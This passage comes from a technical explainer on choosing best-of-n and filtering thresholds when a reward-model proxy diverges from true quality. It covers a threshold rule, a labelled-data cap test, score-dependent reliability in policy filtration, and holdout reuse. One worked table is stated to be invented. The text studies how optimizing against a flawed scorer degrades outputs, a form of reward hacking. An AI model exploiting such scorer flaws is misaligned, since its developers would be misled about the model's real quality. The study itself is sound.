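the average of Q(u) · (1 + n · ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ = 0

The left side is the slope of V. Increasing n slightly makes replies with u above e^(−1/n) more likely and the others less likely. At n = 10, the dividing line is at about the 90th percentile. The slope is zero when the quality gained above the line equals the quality lost below it.

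The researchers tested the method in the usual gold-scorer setting, with 800 prompts, 12,600 replies to each prompt, and proxies with only 44 million parameters. In runs where the gold score rose and then fell, the method found the peak. When the proxy was misleading from the start, the best choice was not to select at all. The method's main drawback is that it needs labels. When those are unavailable, the researchers use an ordinary search over settings instead.

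#### A rule for hard thresholds

The 2025 theorem doesn't cover hard thresholds, which give every rejected item a probability of zero, but a simpler argument does. Slightly raising a threshold removes the items just above it. The average quality of the kept items rises if the removed items were worse than average and falls if they were better.

In the florid pool, replies at a score of 1.5 have an average quality of 1.37, while those above it average 1.43, so the threshold should be higher. Replies at a score of 2 average 1.61, while those above it average 1.33, so a threshold of 2 is too strict. The two averages are equal at a score of about 1.6, where the average quality of the kept replies peaks.

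A developer can check the threshold before training anything by asking people to rate two random samples, one of items just above the cutoff and one of all the kept items. If the items just above the cutoff are clearly better on average, the threshold is too strict. This check is much cheaper than training several models, but it measures only the average quality of individual items, so it misses lost variety and any traits the trained model exaggerates.

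### Testing the top of the score range

Gui and colleagues turn their analysis into a test of whether a reward model is safe for best-of-n:

1. Collect 32 replies per prompt, score them and label each one right or wrong.
2. Split the labelled data in half.
3. On one half, compare the accuracy of the four top-scored replies to each prompt with the accuracy of all 32.
4. If the top four are worse, find the n that gives the highest accuracy on that half and use it as a cap.
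5. Check on the other half that the cap helps, then repeat with the halves swapped.

The 65 combinations of reward model and task described earlier were each tested in both directions, giving 130 cases. A cap clearly helped in only 9 of them, 8 of which were in code generation. Applying the rule to every combination raised average accuracy by less than one percentage point over best-of-32, but the gain was 9.2 points in the six combinations with a faulty top eighth.

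The accuracy of the top-scored replies predicted very well where a cap would help. Given one case that needed a cap and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 98% of the time. The reward model's ordinary accuracy at ranking replies did so 97% of the time, and the difference could easily be chance. The spread of the top scores, which needs no labels, did worse than guessing. Ordinary accuracy is therefore still useful, but the test also shows which values of n are dangerous.

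The quantity in step 3 is the gain in quality from keeping the top eighth of items rather than keeping items at random. A threshold can be too strict even while this gain is still positive. In the florid pool, as the threshold tightens, quality peaks long before the kept replies become worse than the pool as a whole.

A test on 32 replies also can't show that stricter selection is reliable. A fault confined to the top-scoring 0.1% of replies can change the accuracy of best-of-32 by at most about 3 percentage points, but it could determine the result of best-of-1,000. Gui and colleagues advise against ever extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of replies tested.

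### A reward model's reliability depends on the score

Some reward models are most reliable when they give high scores. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) generated ten solutions to each of 164 programming problems, grouped them by reward and compared each group's reward with its share of correct solutions. High and low rewards matched correctness more consistently than moderate ones.

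They used this to choose which solutions to train on with reinforcement learning. As a guide, they used R², which they could calculate before training. R² is the share of variation in actual correctness that a straight-line prediction from the reward explains.

| Solutions used for training | R² before training | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.886 | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| Highest-scoring one only | 0.454 | 75.8% | 71.7% |
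| Those above a threshold | 0.621 | 80.5% | 71.2% |
| Those above a high threshold or below a low one | 0.927 | 81.7% | 75.4% |
| Highest-scoring or lowest-scoring one | 0.952 | 82.4% | 76.2% |

Keeping only high-scoring solutions for reinforcement learning gave the worst results on HumanEval and MBPP, two programming tests. This is weak evidence against strict filtering for ordinary fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning compares good solutions with bad ones and suffers when the bad ones are missing. Fine-tuning the same starting model to imitate the best solutions raised its HumanEval score from 74.2% to 76.9%.

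R² is also a poor guide to how strict a filter should be. Among items with similar scores, the score explains less of the variation, even when strict selection is improving quality. Across the eleven training strategies in the paper, R² correlated with HumanEval scores at 0.80, but the correlation drops to about 0.47 without the strategy that used only the highest-scoring data. It is more useful to measure reliability separately in each part of the score range, because a reward model that is reliable about the correctness of top-scoring code may still overrate top-scoring prose.

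### Testing several thresholds

The methods above examine the data or the selected replies. To find out what a threshold does to a trained model, a developer has to train the model at several thresholds. The chatbot company could do this as follows:

1. Generate 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and score them all.
2. For each prompt, take the top 50%, 20%, 10%, 3% or 1% of replies and choose one of these at random. Also choose one from all 100, as a control.
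3. Train the same starting model on each of the six sets, for the same number of steps. Repeat at least two of the runs with another random seed, to see how much results vary by chance.
4. Have every model answer the same new prompts, and measure the answers with the filter's own scorer, a held-out scorer and a count of variety.
5. Ask people to rate how natural the answers sound, mixed with human-written ones and without labels. Raters should see some answers singly and others in groups of ten from the same source.

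Every training set has 10,000 replies and the same prompts, so a shortage of data can't explain a decline. One pool of a million candidates is enough for all six sets.

The numbers in the next table are invented. Scores are in standard deviations above the control, naturalness runs from 1 to 5, and variety is the number of different openings per 100 answers. With 400 ratings in each cell and a typical standard deviation of one point, each naturalness figure has a margin of error of about 0.1.

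| Replies eligible | Filter's scorer | Held-out scorer | Naturalness, one answer | Naturalness, ten answers | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (control) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 71 |
| Top 50% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 70 |
| Top 20% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 66 |
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 58 |
| Top 3% | 1.5 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 44 |
| Top 1% | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 29 |

If the company chose a threshold using the filter's own score, it would keep the top 1%, which is the worst choice for naturalness. The held-out scorer is a better guide, but it can't separate the top 10% from the top 3%. The two scorers start to diverge at the first cut, while the answers are still getting more natural, so it would be too cautious to stop tightening the threshold there.

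People's ratings of single answers are tied between the top 20% and the top 10%, but their ratings of ten answers are 0.3 higher for the top 20%. That difference is well above its margin of error of about 0.14, so the company should choose the top 20%. Even if both kinds of ratings had been tied, the looser cut would have been safer because it keeps more variety and leaves more room for later rounds of filtering.

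In the table, single answers sound just as natural at the top 10% as at the top 20%, but groups of ten sound less natural, which suggests that the answers have become less varied. At the top 3%, single answers also sound less natural, so the scorer is probably overrating some feature of individual answers. The company should read the highest-scoring replies to find that feature. It should also ask raters separately whether the answers are correct and useful, because the most natural model may not be the most helpful.

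### Why a held-out check wears out

A check is no longer fully held out once the developer has used it to choose a threshold. For example, suppose several settings are equally good and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.05. With five settings, the setting with the best result will look about 0.06 better than it is, on average. With 100 settings, it will look about 0.13 better. Collecting more ratings reduces this error.

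Held-out checks don't help with an error built into the check. If a held-out scorer overrates lists, a developer who tries enough filters will eventually choose one that produces many lists. Choosing one of five settings by its score on the check is a form of best-of-5, which applies at most 0.8 nats of selection toward high scores. Choosing one of 100 applies up to 3.6 nats.

In data-science competitions on Kaggle, contestants can test their models repeatedly on one set of data before a single final test on another. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reports that comparing the two scores often reveals significant overfitting to the reused set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives a method for reusing held-out data more safely. It uses differential privacy to limit how much each test result reveals about any single item.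 This protects against overfitting to particular examples, but it would not correct a biased scorer.

A developer can avoid most of the problem by deciding in advance which thresholds to test and how to choose between them. The developer would then compare the chosen model with the control once more, using new prompts and new raters. If the model fails, the next attempt needs new prompts and raters again, because the previous ones have become part of the search. The same applies after each round of training a model on its own outputs, because each round changes the pool.
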